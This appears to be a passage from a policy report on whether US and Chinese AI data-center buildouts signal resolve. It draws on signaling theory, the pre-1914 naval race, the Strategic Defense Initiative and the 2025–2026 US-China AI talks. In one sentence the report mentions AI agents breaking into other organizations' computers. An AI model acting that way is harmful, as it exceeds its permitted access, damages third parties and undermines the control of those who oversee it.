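Suppose each player thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other is benign. In a single round, a benign player would expect −0.25 from cooperating and 0.25 from defecting, so it would defect, and two benign players would end up in a conflict that neither wanted. Adding an earlier round can prevent this if its stakes are at least half of those in the second round but no higher than them. A hostile player would then rather exploit the other at once than pretend to be friendly, while a benign player would still risk cooperating. Cooperating in the first round therefore proves that a player is benign.

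Kydd showed that such a range exists however little the players trust each other, but it can be narrow. With the payoffs above, when each player sees only a 10 percent chance that the other is benign, the first round has to be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second.

In laboratory experiments, reassurance worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. But players cooperated significantly less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation much harder. Even the best signals left players quite uncertain about each other. If these results carry over to governments, an 11-day training pause is probably too small a first step to reassure anybody, and a full year without frontier training might be too large for a government to risk.

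### Signals in real crises

Evidence from outside the laboratory gives little support to the idea that expensive hardware convinces rivals. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) used records of nuclear deployments abroad from 1950 to 2000 to compare two ways a nuclear power can protect an ally. The nuclear power can announce a commitment to defend the ally, which ties its hands, and it can also station nuclear weapons on the ally's soil, which costs money. Countries with formal alliances with nuclear powers were attacked less often, but stationing weapons there added no further protection. Summarizing the research, Fuhrmann (2014) concluded that a commitment backed by weapons kept elsewhere is just as effective as one backed by weapons on the ally's soil.

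A nuclear power might send weapons mainly to the allies in most danger, which would make the weapons look less useful than they are. Treaty partners also usually share interests and enemies, so they can count on more than a written promise. No comparable treaty obliges Washington or Beijing to keep racing. Still, the result suggests that a visible installation adds little once a rival believes the commitment behind it.

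The case for tied hands also has a weakness. According to Quek, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Alliances may deter attacks for reasons other than a leader's fear of punishment at home.

Pure sunk-cost signals are so rare that historians can hardly test them. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples in the main international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut case. They argue that rather than waste money, a state does better to improve its chances of winning, which they call *balance tilting*, or to pay some of the costs of a war in advance.

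Data centers look like balance tilting, meaning a signal that also shifts the balance of power toward the sender. Quek's sunk-cost experiments are therefore of limited use here, because they isolated sunk costs, which governments rarely use as a signal on their own.

Some of the most persuasive acts in past crises cost little. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence then reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. According to Quek, this report was among the key intelligence that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received just before he wrote to propose a settlement. Preparing hospitals costs far less than a war, but a government that plans to back down has hardly any reason to do it.

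At about the same time, Khrushchev learned that American forces had gone on higher alert and that Washington might be close to intervening in Cuba, so nobody can say how much the hospitals mattered by themselves. Still, the episode suggests that a purchase useful only in a race could be revealing even if it is cheap.

### Germany's Navy Laws

The naval race between Germany and Britain before the First World War is probably the closest historical parallel to a years-long public building program meant partly to influence a rival. Germany's first Navy Law, in 1898, fixed the battle fleet at 19 battleships and required the government to replace each after 25 years. A second law in 1900 doubled the target to 38.

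Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval office in Berlin, wanted the number of ships fixed by law so that the German parliament, the Reichstag, could not cut it in each year's budget. In this report's terms, the fleet was a long series of installment costs, and the law was a tied-hands arrangement, aimed most directly at the Reichstag, to make sure Germany paid them.

But the law also had a foreign purpose. According to the memorandum attached to the 1900 bill, the fleet should be strong enough to make war dangerous even for the greatest naval power, which might lose too many ships to defend its position against others. This idea became known as the *risk theory*. Tirpitz needed Britain to conclude that accommodating Germany was safer than fighting it, which did not require matching the British navy. He also doubted that Britain could afford to keep far enough ahead.

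Britain settled colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907 rather than accommodate Germany. The settlements let it concentrate more of its fleet near home and made it less likely that a third power would exploit its losses. In 1906 it completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made older ones obsolete, including Britain's own. This made the German schedule more threatening, because Germany now had far fewer modern ships to catch up with. In 1908 Germany cut the service life of its battleships from 25 years to 20, so that its shipyards would start four large modern ships a year until 1911.

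British ministers took the German program seriously and feared that the published schedule understated it. Early in 1909 they had signs that German yards were ordering guns and materials ahead of time, and they warned that Germany might have 17 modern capital ships by the spring of 1912, though it turned out to have nine. The British navy asked for six new ships in 1909, and ministers who wanted to save money offered four. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the government ordered eight.

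In 1912 Germany added three battleships to its program. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 percent more modern battleships than Germany's existing schedule called for and build two ships for each one that Germany added. This policy made the two countries' shipbuilding strategic complements, since three more German ships would mean six more British ones. When war began in August 1914, Britain had about 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers in service and Germany had about 17.

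Tirpitz's law was therefore a credible signal, but the strategy failed because Britain built more ships once it believed that Germany would keep building. Britain imported much of its food by sea and thought that having only the second-strongest navy would be a catastrophe, so proof of German determination gave it no reason to give way. In 1907 the British diplomat Eyre Crowe argued that it hardly mattered whether Germany was consciously seeking dominance or drifting, because a German fleet superior to Britain's would be equally dangerous either way.

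Churchill's announcement contained an offer as well as a threat. If Germany skipped a year's three ships, Britain would skip its own five. Germany did not accept. Its fixed schedule made such a bargain harder to strike, since Berlin would have had to undo a law it had designed to resist interference. But the commitment was not absolute. In 1912 and 1913 Germany gave its army a growing share of military spending, because it worried more about France and Russia.

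Battleships have no customers and almost no peaceful use, so British officials did not have to subtract income from the German fleet's cost or ask whether a shipyard was building it for profit. The German state ordered the fleet, paid for it and decided when to use it. In these respects the fleet was a clearer signal about a government than any American data center is, yet it did not persuade Britain to slow down. China's draft plan is closer to the German case, although its data centers would also have paying users.

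### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles, including space-based weapons. The United States spent roughly $30 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative over the next ten years without deploying a working defense. Some admirers of the program later argued that it had won the Cold War by forcing the Soviet Union into an arms race it could not afford.

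Soviet officials read the Strategic Defense Initiative in at least three ways. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, treated it as a threat. Within days of Reagan's speech announcing it, he accused Washington of trying to disarm the Soviet Union, because a country with even a partial shield might be tempted to strike first and use the shield to stop whatever missiles survived. Many officials also feared that weapons in orbit could attack targets on the ground.

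Several leading Soviet scientists thought the shield was close to a bluff. The physicists Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev argued that it could not work as advertised, and that decoys and extra warheads would defeat it for much less than it would cost to build. They had some reason to suspect exaggeration. A 1994 US congressional audit found that the Pentagon had planned to deceive Soviet observers in early tests of a missile interceptor by setting off an explosion if the interceptor passed close to its target. The Pentagon did not use the plan in the successful 1984 test.

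Others, including Mikhail Gorbachev, suspected a trap meant to exhaust the Soviet economy. A government that saw a trap would try to avoid the race that it might have joined if it had seen a threat.

Pavel Podvig, who studied official Soviet documents from the period, found that Moscow quickly identified ways to avoid a technological race with the United States. It approved large research programs on missile defense and space weapons in 1985, and in 1987 it launched a prototype military space station, which failed to reach orbit. But it focused on advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons, which were cheaper ways to defeat a missile shield. The American missile defense program failed to dissuade the Soviet Union from investing in missiles, and it complicated arms control talks more than it helped them.

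Soviet spending figures also do not suggest a ruinous arms race. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein pointed out in 1994 that, on the CIA's revised estimates, Soviet defense spending stayed roughly constant through the 1980s. They thought the American program had, at most, moved some money toward countermeasures. The estimates are rough because Soviet prices and budgets were unreliable, and a steady total could hide a costly shift within it.

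The Soviet Union responded mainly with something other than a shield of its own, so this case does not fit neatly into either complements or substitutes. China could likewise respond to American data centers by stealing trained models, preparing to sabotage the sites or concentrating on the practical use of AI. An analyst who counted only Chinese data centers would miss these responses and might conclude that China was showing restraint.

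Soviet policy also changed while the American program continued. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev refused to agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan confined the program to the laboratory. Four months later he dropped that condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the two countries signed in December 1987. Historians disagree about whether he did so more because he had come to share his scientists' doubts or because he needed an agreement.

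His scientists could make their case partly because nobody could point to a working shield and prove them wrong. By contrast, the largest American data centers are already running, and Chinese developers can judge their value by using the models trained there.

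## What Washington and Beijing said and did about each other's buildouts

On January 23, 2025, two days after Stargate launched, the state-controlled Bank of China promised at least one trillion yuan (about $138 billion) in financing over five years to China's AI industry. Despite the timing, this was probably not a response to Stargate, because a bank can hardly draw up a five-year plan in two days and China had already been building data centers on a large scale for years.

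### What China had already planned

In *China is Keeping a Close Eye on the Stargate Project*, López writes that China is already responding to Stargate. His main evidence is an official Chinese figure of at least 250 advanced data centers and other computing facilities, from June 2024, seven months before Stargate's launch. His summary says these were completed or close to it, but his main text says they were "newly completed or under construction", so the figure doesn't show how many were working.

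Other Chinese programs are older still. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, the government approved the last of eight national computing hubs under "East Data, West Computing", a program to move data processing from the crowded coast to inland provinces with cheap land and plenty of wind and solar power. The table lists the main steps and, for each, the strongest reason to doubt that it was a response to Stargate.

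| Date | Chinese step | Reason to doubt that it answered Stargate |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2022** | Eight national computing hubs | Three years too early |
| **October 2023** | National target for computing capacity by 2025 | Fifteen months too early |
| **June 2024** | At least 250 facilities finished or under construction | Seven months too early |
| **January 17, 2025** | State AI fund of about 60 billion yuan | Four days too early; Washington had tightened its chip rules that week |
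| **January 23, 2025** | Bank of China's trillion yuan | Too soon afterward for a new plan |
| **February 24, 2025** | Alibaba's 380 billion yuan over three years | DeepSeek had just raised interest in Chinese AI |
| **June 2026** | Press reports of the $295 billion draft plan | A new five-year plan had just begun |

Stargate could still have changed the size or timing of the Bank of China's promise. Suppose the bank had planned to promise 800 billion yuan in March. Stargate would then explain the extra 200 billion yuan and why the promise came two months earlier, but not the plan itself. Only an earlier draft could settle this. The bank also had a domestic reason for the promise, since China's leaders had told banks in October 2023 to prioritize lending to technology companies. The bank expects borrowers to repay most of the money, so the promise is a weak signal of resolve even if Stargate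 prompted it.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, is a better candidate because it had a month to react. It announced that it would spend more on cloud and AI infrastructure in three years than it had in the previous ten. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek had become famous a few weeks earlier, and President Xi Jinping had met leading entrepreneurs the week before to encourage private business. With so many possible causes in five weeks, the timing alone doesn't show which one prompted Alibaba's announcement.

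The $295 billion draft came too late to be a quick reaction, and Beijing writes its five-year plans on a regular schedule whatever Washington does. The draft's quota for domestic technology looks more like a response to American export controls than to American data centers.

López quotes two forecasts that give different causes for China's progress. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought that China would narrow the gap "in spite of the Stargate Project" if it kept to its current pace, a forecast that does not depend on China reacting to Stargate. Analysts at the Chinese bank CMB expected China to increase its AI and chip investments significantly "in response to US AI dominance". Only the CMB forecast supports the view that rivals respond by building faster, and it concerns American dominance in general, which includes models and chips as well as data centers.

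### Bubble, trap or threat

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, was one of the most prominent Chinese skeptics of American spending, though his own company was also spending heavily. In March 2025 he told an investment conference in Hong Kong that he saw the beginning of a bubble. He said American companies were investing ahead of demand and that he didn't think sums like $500 billion were entirely necessary. Alibaba had announced its 380 billion yuan plan a month earlier, and in September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, promised to spend more than that.

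Tsai may have been sincere, since a company can think its competitors are overspending and still need more computers itself. He also had a commercial reason to criticize the American buildout, because a company that cannot buy the best American chips benefits if investors think nobody needs so many. Either way, his opinion was a poor guide to what Alibaba would do next.

China's leaders have also worried about waste. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was talking about provinces that copy one another, and Chinese local governments had already built data centers that stood empty, so his remark is evidence that Beijing wanted to avoid overbuilding. Such restraint would also be a sensible defense if Washington were trying to lure China into ruinous spending, as some Soviet officials suspected of the Strategic Defense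 Initiative, but the remark isn't evidence that Beijing believed this was happening.

China's leaders have expressed concern that others might monopolize AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. A year later, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He didn't name the United States. He offered to help developing countries build up their own AI, and later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

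This is closer to seeing resolve than a bluff, since a leader who expected a country to give up would have little reason to warn of its monopoly. But Xi responded by trying to win partners and users abroad, which an analyst who looked only for new Chinese data centers would miss.

By late 2026 Chinese officials and state media were judging American intentions largely by export controls. A November editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of contradicting its words with its deeds by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Signaling theory gives some support for judging intentions this way, because an export ban comes directly from the government, unlike a private data center.

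### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day before Stargate launched. The model performed close to OpenAI's best on many reasoning tests, and users could download it for free. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors had begun to doubt that AI would need so many chips.

Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's published estimate that the final training run for V3, the earlier model on which it built R1, cost $5.6 million. The run used about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each. As DeepSeek noted, the estimate left out earlier research and experiments. Stargate's $500 billion was about 90,000 times as large, but it was for four years of construction, and the chips would serve users as well as train models. Comparing the two sums therefore reveals almost nothing about which country was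 using its money better.

Still, the release weakened the assumption that a country needed hundreds of billions of dollars to stay near the frontier. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also welcomed it, because companies might get the same results for less money.

Within two weeks of the fall in Nvidia's shares, Alphabet forecast $75 billion of capital spending for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both far more than in 2024. An observer in Beijing could have taken this as determination, since the companies kept building after learning that a rival could do more with less. But on the day of the crash, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had predicted that cheaper AI would increase use so much that total demand would grow, an effect economists call the *Jevons paradox*. If the other companies agreed with him, they had a commercial reason to keep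 building and needed no resolve to do so.

In China, too, DeepSeek's success led to more construction. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips, and had never been money. More efficient methods eased the chip shortage and also made each chip worth more to the company that had it.

DeepSeek's release was not a signal from Beijing, although an analyst could read one into its timing, on the day of Trump's inauguration. According to Graylin, neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. He describes Chinese AI as a commercial industry whose companies compete for survival, though the state can direct them when it sees critical interests at stake. The view that commercial building reveals little about a state therefore applies to some Chinese companies as well as to American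 ones.

### American arguments from Chinese power plants

The clearest American claim about Chinese determination came in November 2024, two months before Stargate. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people at nearly every task. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward such systems. But Graylin thinks China is not running the same race.

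American companies then used DeepSeek as a reason to build. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek's work showed the American lead was "not wide" and narrowing. Two months later, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Sam Altman testified that the United States was ahead of China, though not by a huge amount of time, and that the cost of AI would eventually converge to the cost of energy.

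Energy was also central to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published on July 23, 2025. The administration complained that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had "rapidly built out their grid". On the same day, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centers and their power supply. That October, OpenAI told the White House in another submission that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. It called the difference an "electron gap" and asked the government to help the country build 100 gigawatts a year.

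These figures show what China can do, but they are almost no evidence of its resolve to race. More than 350 of the 429 gigawatts were wind and solar power, which produce well below their full capacity on average, and China was building them for its whole economy. Factories, air conditioners and electric cars would have needed most of that power even without generative AI, so a government that was not resolved to race would also have built most of these power plants.

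OpenAI also wanted permits, power and public support for its own projects, so it had a strong reason to emphasize the comparison with China. Graylin observes that AI companies and their investors are the loudest supporters of the idea that the first country to develop such systems will gain a decisive advantage. They argue that American companies can't accept regulation because China would not slow down. Graylin rejects this argument because he considers China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world.

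By November 2026 some American officials were describing China as weaker. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was trying to build its own chips and was "probably many years behind" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026, reprinted from Reuters). He still thought American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he considered the best defense against Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

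Altman was comparing AI in general and Bessent was talking about chips, so they did not contradict each other. But if a small lead and a large lead are both reasons to build, news about China will rarely change what Washington decides. American construction would then be neither a strategic complement to Chinese construction nor a strategic substitute for it. Washington would be building what it and its companies wanted and citing China in support.

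### The chips China did not order

China's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip may reveal more about its resolve than its data centers do. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the chip to China under license, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval to buy it. Graylin infers from remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Nvidia had still sold none there by the spring of 2026. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders".

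By limiting purchases, Beijing gave up computing power that its developers could have used immediately. The sacrifice is visible and was the government's own choice, but several kinds of government might make it.

- A government preparing for a long race might accept slower progress now so that Chinese chipmakers get the orders they need to improve.
- A government in no hurry to reach the frontier would lose little by waiting.
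- A government that expected the winner to take everything within two years would want every good chip it could get.

A government that holds back its own companies is not racing at full speed now, though it may intend to later. The restrictions are therefore evidence against the third kind of government, the kind many American advocates of racing describe, but they don't distinguish between the first two.

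Low chip orders may also understate how much American computing Chinese companies want, because they can rent advanced chips in data centers abroad. The Commerce Department evidently thought so. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Talks in the autumn of 2026

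Washington and Beijing held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, they made AI part of their trade negotiations for the first time, at a round in the United States. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) carried the Chinese Commerce Ministry's announcement of the session on September 24. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the session, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

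After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a permanent AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed mainly in the name. The White House used Trump's preferred term, calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised one "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

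Trump indicated the limits of the agreement on September 26, when he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The Chinese agenda for November was practical. In Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, the writer proposed three topics:

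- a common definition of serious AI risks and a scale for ranking them;
- rules on which incidents the two governments must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them doesn't;
- a place for AI in broader exchanges, so that China and other countries have a full say.

None of these would limit how fast either country trains models or how many data centers it builds. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. His proposal comes closer to regulating the companies, but it would still restrain releases more directly than construction.

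The table separates what each side said that autumn from what it did.

| Date in 2026 | Said | Done |
|---|---|---|
| **September 24–26** | Trump: no brakes on AI | Both governments set up a dialogue and agreed on an incident channel |
| **November 10** | Bessent: no illusions about the two countries' differences | Technical talks, with nothing to announce |
| **November 12** | China Daily: American words and deeds conflict | |
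| **November 16** | | Washington tightened chip rules |
| **November 19** | Trump: opposition to any global rules that would "stifle" the technology; Xi: a call to keep AI under human control | The leaders reached an unwritten understanding on military AI |
| **December 1** | China's Commerce Ministry: Washington is trying to suppress Chinese AI | |

American officials gave different impressions of how much the talks had achieved. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" and called them "a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

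Trump and Xi met nine days later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a less specific account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

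Neither government included the military understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how it would work or how anybody would monitor compliance. The governments would also have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. An unwritten promise that nobody can check is close to cheap talk. The understanding also concerns how armed forces use AI and would not prevent either country from developing more powerful systems.

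UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed November 27 for the next round of the dialogue. Whether or not the delegations met that day, the dispute over chips continued. UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政* reports that on December 1 China's Commerce Ministry complained about a long list of American measures. The list included sanctions on a Chinese AI startup, wider restrictions on American investment, and the limits on renting computing power abroad. The ministry called those limits an attempt to suppress China's AI development.

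### What the talks are evidence of

A government that never intends to slow down would still want a channel for discussing AI incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organizations' computers that summer, and the next such attack could hit China. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that such an intrusion was not deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew for more than two decades afterward. Willingness to talk about accidents is therefore weak evidence against the view that the buildouts reflect resolve.

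The agenda that Yuyuan Tantian described included no offer of Chinese restraint, which would count against that view if the spending were supposed to have worked already. The talks would have been a convenient place for China to make such an offer if American construction had persuaded it to give way. American pressure may have helped bring China to the table, but Beijing had advocated international cooperation on AI for years.

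The talks are weak evidence against the view that the announcements are bluff. A government that secretly wanted to stop had an excellent opportunity to propose that both sides do so, and could have presented the proposal as statesmanship. Suppose an unresolved American government would have made such an offer 30 percent of the time, and a resolved one 5 percent of the time. An observer who started at even odds and saw no offer should raise the probability that Washington is resolved to about 58 percent. The change is small because an unresolved government might also have stayed silent in the hope that China would give in first, or made the offer privately.

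Trump's public refusals add a little to this. In Shenzhen he promised that the United States would not allow anything "to control or stifle" the technology. That promise ties his hands only if somebody would punish him for breaking it, and some of his opponents want a slowdown. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded to a warning from Meta's head of AI by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. If Trump agreed to a slowdown with Xi, he would anger many of his allies but could expect some support from Democrats.

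The autumn's events largely fit the view that commercial building is weak evidence about a state. American companies kept building because they expected customers, while Washington and Beijing discussed incidents, testing and military decisions. A private data center in Texas did not stop Washington from joining the talks, and nothing the two governments announced required its owner to change anything.

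If chips count as part of the buildout, there is more support for the view that rivals respond by building faster. Beijing objected strongly to American limits on Chinese computing, and Bessent linked China's low orders for American chips to its effort to make its own. This looks like the beginning of a spiral in which each government's precautions give the other a reason to become more independent. But Beijing was reacting to a restriction on China's computing power, and a new American data center would not necessarily have the same effect.

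Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has an explanation that does not follow from any of the four views. He thinks Trump felt able to approve the talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. A government that feels safe can more easily discuss shared dangers, so a large buildout might make the government building it more willing to negotiate, even if it does nothing to persuade the rival. But a leader who talks because he is ahead may stop when his lead shrinks, and he has little reason to negotiate that lead away.

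Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A further promise there to report incidents would fit all four views. A joint limit on the size of training runs, with some way to check it, would be much stronger evidence that both governments were willing to slow down together.
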